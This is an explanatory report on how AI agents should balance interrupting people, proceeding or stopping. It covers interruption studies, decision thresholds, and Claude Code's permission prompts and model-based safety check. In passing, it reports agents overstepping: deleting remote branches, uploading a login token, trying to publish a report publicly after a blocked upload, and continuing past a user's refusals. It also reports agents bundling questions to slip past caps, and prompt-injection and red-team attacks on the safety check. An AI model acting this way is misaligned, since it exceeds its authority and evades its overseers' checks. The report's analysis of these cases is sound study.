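# The cost of human attention in automated work: when a system should interrupt, proceed or stop

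## What interruptions and corrections cost, and how both are measured

Many automated systems keep a human in the loop: someone who must approve an action, answer a question or check a result before the task counts as finished. They do this because people catch mistakes that machines make. But that person usually has other work, and a system that asks too often, or produces results that need repair, can take more of their time than it saves. Designers of office software wrote rules for this trade-off in the 1990s. It has become more pressing with AI agents, language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a booking form.

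Suppose an office manager tells an agent to book a hotel room for a visiting colleague. The room must cost no more than 150 euros a night, be within walking distance of the office and allow free cancellation. The agent finds only one candidate, at 146 euros. The hotel's page doesn't make clear whether the price includes city tax, and the manager never said whether her limit does. The agent can book the room anyway, ask the manager, or abort, which means deliberately ending the task before it is complete and saying why.

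Each of the manager's conditions is a constraint, something the result must satisfy. Deadlines, permissions and required tools can also be constraints. If no room satisfies all three conditions, the task is infeasible, meaning the agent can't complete it with its tools. Continuing anyway is a false continuation. The opposite mistake is a false stop, where the agent aborts a task it could have completed. Asking and refusing are both forms of abstention, an agent's decision to withhold an action. Abstention matters most before an irreversible action, such as a non-refundable booking. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it or if undoing it would take a lot of money or effort.

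What the agent should do depends on how likely the booking is to fail and how much of the manager's time each option would take. Psychologists and software researchers have been measuring that time for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

### Measuring an interruption

In this report, an interruption is a request from a system that takes a person's attention away from what they were doing. Psychologists define the word slightly differently. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* defines it as a break in a task that the person intends to resume and complete. That intention matters because much of the disruption occurs when the person returns to the task.

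The simplest thing to record is the number of requests, but researchers must first decide which requests to count. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts only those the agent chose to make, excluding logins and confirmations that company policy requires. The paper also shows that this count can mislead, because it treats unnecessary and necessary questions alike. Asking a shopper to confirm the only order on their account counts the same as asking them to approve a replacement product, which only the shopper can do. The researchers scored conversations on how readable and necessary the questions were, then had people compare pairs with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, people found the worse-scoring conversation more effortful 75% of the time.

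Time to answer is the time between when a request appears and when someone replies. It is easy to log but can easily be misread, because it includes both the time the request sat unseen and the time someone spent on it. A reply that arrives after two hours may have taken only thirty seconds of attention.

Resumption lag is the time from the end of the interruption, when time to answer stops, to the first step back on the original task. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University studied it with a simple seven-step computer task, and found that people took longer than normal over the next step after an on-screen interruption of only five seconds (Medical Xpress, *Now where was I again?*, 2009). Researchers also count errors after resuming, which follow a quite different pattern from the lag.

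The last common measure is self-rated workload, usually on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after a block of work. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time demand, effort, frustration and people's view of their own performance. Because it measures how the work felt, it can reveal a burden that doesn't show up in completion times or error counts.

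A system can also occupy people without asking them anything. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use AI agents daily about the minutes they spend waiting for one to finish. One said that a run might end "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten of the 12 said they often watched the agent work in order to catch wrong assumptions, and mostly felt they were wasting time. Eleven reported switching to another work task, which often held them longer than they intended. The sample is small and comes from one large technology company, so the proportions mean little outside it, but the interviews still show that counting an agent's requests would miss these demands on people's time.

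### What two experiments found

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, answer email in a laboratory. Each participant played a human resources manager just back from vacation, with a fact sheet and an inbox to clear quickly, correctly and politely. Everyone worked through three blocks of 12 emails, one block without interruptions. In the other two, a "supervisor" in another room interrupted with questions about every two minutes, by telephone for half the participants and by instant message for the rest. The questions in one of these blocks were about human resources, like the emails, and those in the other were about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

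The researchers timed each block and subtracted the time participants spent on the interruptions themselves. The remaining time was shorter in the interrupted blocks, although it should have been longer if getting back into the emails takes time. Participants averaged 22.77 minutes without interruptions, 20.31 minutes with questions on the same subject and 20.60 with unrelated ones. Errors and politeness did not differ measurably. The emails got shorter, from about 31 words to about 29 with same-subject questions, so some of the saving came from writing less.

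Scores on the workload questionnaire, to which the researchers had added a scale for stress, were worse with interruptions, however. On scales from 1 to 20, stress rose from 6.92 without interruptions to 9.46 and 9.13 in the two interrupted conditions, and frustration rose from 4.73 to 6.63 and 6.48. Effort and time pressure also increased. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time work faster to compensate, and that this puts them under strain. This is an interpretation, and they acknowledge that each interruption may well have caused a delay that faster work later made up, since they did not measure speed right after interruptions. A session with about 20 minutes of work per block also cannot show whether people would adapt or wear out over a week.

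This result is a problem for anyone evaluating a system that asks questions, because someone who measured only time on task and error rates in this experiment would have concluded that interruptions every two minutes do no harm, and possibly some good.

The second experiment found harm where the first found none. *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested how short an interruption can be and still make people lose their place. Participants repeatedly went through seven steps in order, each represented by a letter of the word UNRAVEL. On every step the screen showed a letter and a digit, and the step determined which feature participants had to judge. For U, they judged whether one character was underlined or in italics, and for N, whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. The screen didn't show which step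 came next. Each step had its own pair of answer keys, so the researchers could separate sequence errors (doing the wrong step) from wrong answers on the right step.

A box interrupted each of the 300 undergraduate participants 40 times, about once every six steps, and they typed a few characters into it before resuming the task. For the 200 who typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, the rate of sequence errors was 5.8% on the first step after an interruption and 1.8% on later steps. For the 100 who typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, the rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The longer interruptions therefore produced about one extra error per 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one per 43. The effect was gone by the second step after the interruption.

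Interruptions did not increase ordinary wrong answers. People could still judge letters and colors, but they lost their place in the task. In the first experiment, they were also more likely after an interruption to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. For someone paying a stack of invoices, repeating a step could mean paying the same invoice twice.

Responses slowed only from 2.73 to 3.04 seconds after the longer interruptions, and the shorter ones doubled the rate of sequence errors without measurably affecting speed. A study that relied on resumption lag would have found no harm from a three-second interruption. Altmann and colleagues point out that earlier work usually shows the reverse, with long delays and few errors, perhaps because richer displays let people spend time reconstructing where they were. Their own task was designed to give no such help and to generate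 many slips. Its error rates should therefore not be applied to office work, but the need to measure errors as well as delay still holds there.

Findings on whether interruptions lower the quality of work are mixed. *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions both slowed people's work and made it worse. The decision-making study, however, found no overall decline in the quality of people's choices. The damage seems to depend on what the person has to hold in mind and whether anything in front of them helps them recall it.

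### Where the 23 minutes come from

Neither experiment supports the best-known number in this field. According to UC Irvine's notice of a *Forbes* article, Gloria Mark found that an interrupted person needs more than 23 minutes to regain full concentration. In a later article for the University of California's newsroom, Schelenz writes that recovery can take almost half an hour.

The figure comes from fieldwork, and Mark described it more carefully. She told Gallup that her team had shadowed 36 managers, analysts, developers and other office workers for three days each, timing everything they did. People resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and typically worked on about two other tasks in between. The slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), give the same numbers and put the intervening tasks at 1.92.

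The 23 minutes include time people spent on other work, including the interruption itself, whatever they did after it and possibly a break. The figure is neither a resumption lag nor a measure of regained focus, which the study did not measure. In about 44% of the interruptions, people broke off their work of their own accord.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a published paper from the same line of research, reports a slightly different average along with its spread. The researchers observed 24 people at a company that provides IT and accounting services. These workers resumed 77.2% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of 54 minutes and 48 seconds. Because the time away can't be negative, a standard deviation more than twice the average means that a few very long absences pull the average up, and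 most returns must have been a good deal quicker.

Interruptions still disrupt work. Informants described losing their thread and duplicating effort, and one said, "I forget what I was testing and I might retest the same thing." But a designer who counts 23 minutes of lost time for every question a system asks is using the wrong number, and the error is large enough to change what the system should do, as the arithmetic below shows.

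### Measuring rework

Rework is the human time that goes into finding, undoing and correcting faults in automated output. In the hotel booking example, the manager compares the confirmation with her conditions. This is review time, and she spends it whether or not the booking meets them. If the price is over the limit, she cancels and chases the refund, which is undo time. Then she finds another room herself, which is redo time. Machine translation researchers often count a corrector's edits instead of timing some of this work.

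Missed errors, the faults that get past review, are the hardest part of rework to measure because nobody is recording time when they happen. For example, a reviewer approves an expensive booking, and weeks later the accounts department rejects the claim. The person who has to deal with the problem may never have seen the agent's output. A log of approvals doesn't show missed errors either. To estimate them, somebody has to recheck a sample of approved work, or plant known faults and count how many reviewers miss.

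An approval rate isn't enough on its own because it doesn't show how many faults the reviewer missed. For example, two systems might each send 100 results for approval. The first sends 2 faulty results, and the reviewer rejects both. The second sends 10 faulty results, and the reviewer rejects 2 of them. Both have an approval rate of 98%, even though the second reviewer let eight faults through. The rate would be the same if that reviewer had rejected two results at random without reading any.

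Habituation and automation bias can both lead reviewers to approve actions without enough checking. Habituation means that a person responds less to a prompt or alert that appears often. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking, and it can affect someone who sees only one suggestion a day. Researchers have tested for it in radiologists, among others. Pu and colleagues interviewed one agent user who could not follow what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it".

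Request counts have a similar flaw. A system can reduce its count to zero by never asking, but people then have to redo the work it got wrong. A fair comparison of two systems adds the attention each system's requests take to the work of repairing its mistakes, with both measured in the same unit.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* showed how a program can make the comparison while it runs. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action. His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting because of it. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user whether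 they wanted one, or do nothing.

Begin with just two options, acting and doing nothing. Write p for the probability that the user has the goal in question, here a wish to schedule. There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

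EU stands for expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The software should take the option with the higher EU. Setting the two lines equal gives a threshold probability p*, above which the software should act. If b is the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, and c the harm of acting when they don't, then p* = c / (b + c). The threshold is one half when an unwanted calendar does as much harm as a wanted one does good, and two thirds when the harm is twice the good.

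Asking adds a third line to the comparison. A needless question usually annoys less than a needless action, and asking before a welcome action is usually a little worse than just acting. In that case there are two thresholds for p. The software does nothing below the first, asks between them, and acts above the second. If a question is too disruptive, either doing nothing or acting is better than asking at every p, and the middle zone disappears.

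The user's attention affects the utilities. If somebody is deep in another task, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so the threshold for acting goes up. If they are in a hurry, missing help they wanted does more harm, so the threshold goes down. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer emails. Human colleagues also time their interruptions. In the 2005 field study, people who sat beside their teammates listened for the end of a phone call before interrupting. Interruptions cut short 62.9% of these people's stretches of work, compared with 49.3% for people who sat apart, but those who sat together worked longer before switching (nearly 12 minutes, compared with 10).

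Horvitz also advised that when software is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly, to spare the user "costly undoing or backtracking". For example, if LookOut could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

A system could have more than three options. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper that reports no experiments, adds monitoring, deferring and escalating to someone else. The hotel booking has three options, which are enough to show how the arithmetic works.

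### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. They are minutes of the manager's time, so lower is better, and p now stands for the chance that the booking fails because the tax takes it over the limit. A low p therefore favors going ahead, which is the reverse of Horvitz's scale.

Reviewing a finished booking takes the manager 5 minutes. If the booking has failed, undoing it takes another 20 minutes and redoing it by hand takes 30. If the agent aborts, she spends 2 minutes reading its stop report and 30 doing the task herself, 32 in all. Answering a question takes her 4 minutes, including the time to get back to what she was doing. Her answer settles the doubt, and the agent then either completes a booking, which she reviews as usual, or aborts.

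| Option | If the booking would succeed | If it would fail | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5 | 55 | 5 + 50p |
| Ask | 9 | 36 | 9 + 27p |
| Abort | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Proceeding is cheapest when p is below about 0.17. From there to about 0.85 the agent should ask, and above 0.85 it should abort.

The thresholds are easier to remember in terms of the two kinds of mistake. A false continuation takes 55 minutes where aborting would have taken 32, so it wastes 23 (the match with the popular figure is a coincidence). A false stop takes 32 minutes where proceeding would have taken 5, so it wastes 27. Asking a 4-minute question is better than proceeding when p × 23 is more than 4, which means p is above about 0.17. It is better than aborting when (1 − p) × 27 is more than 4, which means p is below about 0.85.

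They also show that as each question takes more of a person's time, the range of p in which the agent should ask shrinks from both ends, and it vanishes once a question takes more than about 12.4 minutes. After that, the agent should proceed when p is below 0.54 and abort when it is above. If a question takes 23 minutes, as the popular figure suggests, the agent should never ask.

Now suppose the manager misses half of the failures instead of catching them all, and that each missed failure adds 200 minutes as the rejected claim goes back and forth. A failed booking then adds 50 minutes half the time and 200 the other half, an average of 125, so proceeding takes 5 + 125p minutes. The times for asking and aborting don't change, because the answer to the question stops the bad bookings before anybody has to review them. Asking now takes less time than proceeding once p exceeds about 0.04.

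Suppose an agent sees a one in ten chance that it is wrong. With a reviewer who catches every error, proceeding loses 10 minutes and asking loses 11.7, so the agent should proceed. With a reviewer who misses half the errors, proceeding loses 17.5 minutes, so the same agent should ask on the same task. An evaluation that leaves out missed errors will therefore make systems seem to ask too often when they may not be asking often enough.

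The example assumes, among other things, that p, the chance of failure, is known. An agent that estimates p at 0.10 when it is really 0.30 will book the room, with an expected loss of 20 minutes. Asking first would have reduced that to about 17. The difference is small here but would be much larger if each missed failure wasted 200 minutes.

It also assumes that the manager's answer settles the matter. If half of her answers don't help the agent decide, and it then falls back on the better of its other two options, asking is worthwhile only between about 0.35 and 0.70. She also has to be available. The example doesn't account for delay, and a good room may be gone by the time she replies.

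Adding everything up in minutes also treats a minute of review in a quiet hour as equal to a minute taken from the middle of a delicate procedure. The UNRAVEL results suggest that interrupting the procedure can cause an error in it, and the email experiment suggests that it causes strain, which a measure of time misses. The calculation also assumes that undoing an action always takes 20 minutes. For an irreversible action there may be no such figure, and the failure column would need a far larger number, or the agent would need a rule that it must always ask.

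The assumption most likely to fail in daily use is that the manager will spend the same 4 minutes on the hundredth question as on the first and answer it just as carefully. As she becomes habituated to the questions, she will probably answer faster, which will look like an improvement in any log of response times, but her answers will be less useful.

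## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Programmers who use coding agents have been answering large numbers of permission prompts for some time. The best-documented case is Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the agent's original default settings as "purposefully conservative". Users had to approve every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) before the agent could carry it out.

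A shell command can delete files, send data to another machine or change a live database, and the user may have no way to reverse it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from early 2026, lists incidents from within the company. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

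Asking first meant constant interruption. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated assistant took 142 seconds to do so, or about 8 seconds each. As a rough guide, 100 prompts at that rate would take 13 minutes, not counting any resumption lag. People also have to stay nearby to answer the prompts, so they can't start a long task and leave.

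### What the approval rates show

Users approved 93% of the prompts, according to the engineering post. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company doesn't explain the difference, but the two posts may cover different users or periods.

Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. By the time of the August post, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, often one so broad that it let the agent run any Python script. Users seem to rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. New users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users more, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely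 exist anywhere else*. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites usage records in which experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be watching the agent work instead of approving each action.

A high approval rate can hide missed errors, but it doesn't show whether people have stopped reading. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.5% of prompts, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks 97% is high enough to suggest reflexive clicking.

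Users treat plans very differently from permission prompts. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are clearly willing to say no to the agent. The two rates don't measure the same thing, though, since someone can reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way.

Developers are also best placed to make this kind of judgment. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users can check a plan against what they want, but to judge a single command they have to predict what it will do to a computer.

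Sometimes a permission prompt doesn't contain enough information for the user to judge whether an action is safe. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a standard command that deletes old build files and recompiles a program. The same command can be safe in one project and harmful in another, because its effect depends on the project's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

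### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured missed errors directly by planting a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

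The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place, checking whether an action is dangerous and whether the user's instructions cover it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had blocked.

The rest of the table follows from these numbers. The testers blocked 143 commands, 6 of which the check allowed, so the testers and the check both blocked the other 137. Neither blocked the remaining 110 commands.

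| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the 937 that the check stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. They may have caught fewer because commands that the check misses often look harmless to people too.

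The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so habituation within the session can explain only a small part of the misses. On these figures, reducing the number of prompts and changing nothing else could at best bring people back to blocking about 17%.

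With this many testers, the margin of error around 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The artificial setting is a bigger worry. Testers were paid to get through a session in a disposable environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they might have approved commands they would refuse at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful.

The decline during a session is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts, or whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the later group could contain more people who click quickly, because they get through more prompts.

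The check's 89% has a different weakness, because the study planted no safe commands and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The engineering post partly fills this gap. Anthropic ran an earlier version of the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

That version did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic had collected 52 actions in which the agent overstepped and an employee either refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The check let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed set of code changes as permission to overwrite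 the history of the shared code.

Cases like that are harder than the "clearly dangerous" commands in the later study, so the drop in the miss rate from 17% to 11% doesn't show that the check improved. Anthropic also gives no figure for how well ordinary users would have done on the 52 actions. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### Harm in real sessions

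Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live service's database.

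Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so a difference in how often the safety system flags sessions in each mode could create such a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, 6 of them seriously harmful, and the system flags all 6 in both. If it flags 100 sessions in total in manual mode but 250 in auto mode, the rates will be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how often its system flagged sessions in each mode.

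Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's changes on his behalf, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out. If other people also save it for more delicate work, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents no matter how good the check is. Using a model as the grader also adds some uncertainty, since the August post doesn't compare its grades with human reviewers' grades.

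Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers leave it running for longer. It also designed these comparisons and decided which to publish. I would therefore want

 to see someone else repeat the main result before relying on the exact figures.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the 1,053-tester study. People did much better in the closest experiment, Yan's. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

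Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. More than a third of them were worth refusing, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. The seven actions also varied in how objectionable they were. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. They blocked the other six actions 68% of the time.

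Yan also tested whether people decide better when the system asks less often. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the actions and left ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than those who saw every prompt. Another 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they usually said yes, and only about 40% of the overreaching actions were blocked in the end. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that asking less often is enough to make people answer more carefully, but it can't explain the results, because the designs differed in several ways and no real money was at stake.

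Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes still often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. This habit was more common among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). Heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers and self-reports.

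People also miss faults when they are paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent whose output contained hidden defects. They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of 71 attempts, yet they fixed the problem in only 27.8% of attempts in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Those faults were in finished work, which people can examine at length, and people usually have less information when they answer a permission prompt.

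Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, found the argument against constant prompts convincing, but he noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026). His main worry was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test this, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection the check adds.

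Other outside tests found weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the check with invented cases. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made changes. Yan also cites AmPermBench, a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

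### What happens after a block

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. Most actions now go ahead without a prompt, so people mainly need to pay attention when auto mode's check refuses one.

The agent can continue the task after a refusal. It receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Usually it finds one or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next. When the check blocks something harmless, usually the agent makes one more attempt and the user spends no time on it.

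After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is present, for example because a script is running the agent overnight, the process ends.

Mistaken blocks alone should rarely trigger this limit. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate 20 of them, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent. They aren't fully independent, because an agent may try several versions of the same harmless step, but a run of blocks is still good evidence that the agent is stuck or is trying to do something it shouldn't. The limit also restricts how many chances an agent has to get a harmful action past an imperfect check. If each attempt had a separate 17% chance of getting through, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three would succeed, and an agent with unlimited attempts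 would almost certainly succeed.

An agent that looks for another route after being refused permission can cause problems. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may be objecting to that one step or to any solution that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which.

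Users can settle some of these questions in advance with deny rules, which apply in every mode, including the one that skips prompts, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

For everything else, reaching the limit brings back manual approval, under which testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. People may look more closely at a prompt that follows three refusals than at their fiftieth routine request. Anthropic's published tests don't cover that situation, and in Yan's experiment, seeing fewer prompts didn't make people stricter.

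## Clarifying questions when attention is limited

An agent asks a clarifying question when it doesn't yet know what the person wants, whereas a permission prompt comes later, when the agent has chosen an action and needs approval. The hotel agent asked the manager a clarifying question about city tax, but it might have found the answer itself, for instance in the records of an earlier booking.

Zhang and colleagues give an agent a fixed allowance of clarifying questions per task and penalize each one it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that question the same person, so each question may delay another. The two papers differ on what burden a question imposes and on whether an agent that asks less is doing better.

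### A cap and a price

An interruption budget is a limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask in one session, not counting compulsory logins and confirmations. The agent's instructions state the limit. Once the agent reaches it, the software blocks further optional questions and tells the agent to continue with what it knows.

To allow for differences between questions, Zhang and colleagues also calculate an attention cost for each one:

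cost = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

A language model gives both scores. Readability runs from 0 to 20 and reflects how easily the user can understand the message and decide how to reply. Value runs from 0 to 10 and is high only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't already contain it and the agent can't look it up with its tools. The model's input includes the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a lucky outcome can't raise the scores.

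Suppose an airline's agent asks a customer whether she would accept a later flight to keep her window seat. The judge gives the question 16 for readability and 9 for value, so its cost is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. Later the agent sends a long, muddled message asking for a booking number she has already typed in. This message scores 8 for readability and 2 for value, so its cost is 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4, almost as much as two questions like the first. A session's cost is the sum of the costs of its questions.

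Even a perfect question adds 1 to the attention used, so asking it can only help by improving how well the agent does the task.

### What the caps saved and lost

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on 382 tasks in retail, airline, telecom and online shopping, with three trials per model. Another language model played the customer, opening with a vague request and giving details only when the agent asked. One shopping task began "Find me milks & creams", but the simulated shopper also had dietary requirements, a package size and a price limit that it did not mention at first. Each benchmark then scored the result against the customer's full goal. The average scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

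| Cap on questions | Attention cost saved | Task reward | Share of uncapped reward | Share of the gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No cap | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

Agents with capped questions kept 86% to 94% of the reward, but those percentages understate the effect of the caps, because agents that asked nothing still earned 72%. The last column is a better guide. Asking freely added 14 points, and a cap of one question lost about half of them.

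Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the user minds being asked. The three-question cap lowered task quality by 2.8 points and saved about 1.6 units of attention, or roughly 1.8 points per unit. The cap is therefore better only for users who would give up more than about 1.8 points to avoid one unit. The study doesn't show whether real customers would.

The results for different kinds of task also differ widely from the averages. In online shopping, a single question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because the system can ask for the size, brand and price limit in one message. In the other three domains, a single question kept only 20% to 35% of the gain.

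Agents can get around a cap that counts messages by bundling several questions into one message. Under a one-question cap, 64% of their messages contained more than one question, up from 53% without a cap. The number of separate questions still fell by 68%, so bundling didn't matter much here.

The exempt requests matter more. Sessions averaged between three and four of them (logins and compulsory confirmations), more than the number of optional questions. If each one also counts as 1, the savings from the caps shrink from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%. The smaller figures are probably closer to the customer's experience, since customers have to answer compulsory confirmations too.

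Gentler methods did worse. Instructing agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter adapted from Horvitz's rule, in which the agent estimated how much each question would reduce its uncertainty and asked only if the estimate was high enough. With this filter, attention cost rose by 4%. Among the questions that passed, the agent's estimates did not correlate with the judge's value scores. This result concerns only one adaptation of the method, but it is a reason for caution about the hotel booking calculation, which assumed that the agent could estimate its own chance of failure.

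Models also differed greatly in how much they gained from asking questions. On the telecom tasks, with no cap on questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. If a user values a unit of attention at three points, the three models that ask most efficiently do best with two or three questions, and the other five do best with one. A larger allowance therefore makes the most sense for agents that already ask well.

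### Checking questions against memory

A cap limits the number of questions but doesn't improve the selection. Zhang and colleagues added a review step to improve it. Before a question goes out, the same language model checks it against a stored copy of everything the user has said and a running summary of the task. The model can then approve the question, replace it with a better one or block it.

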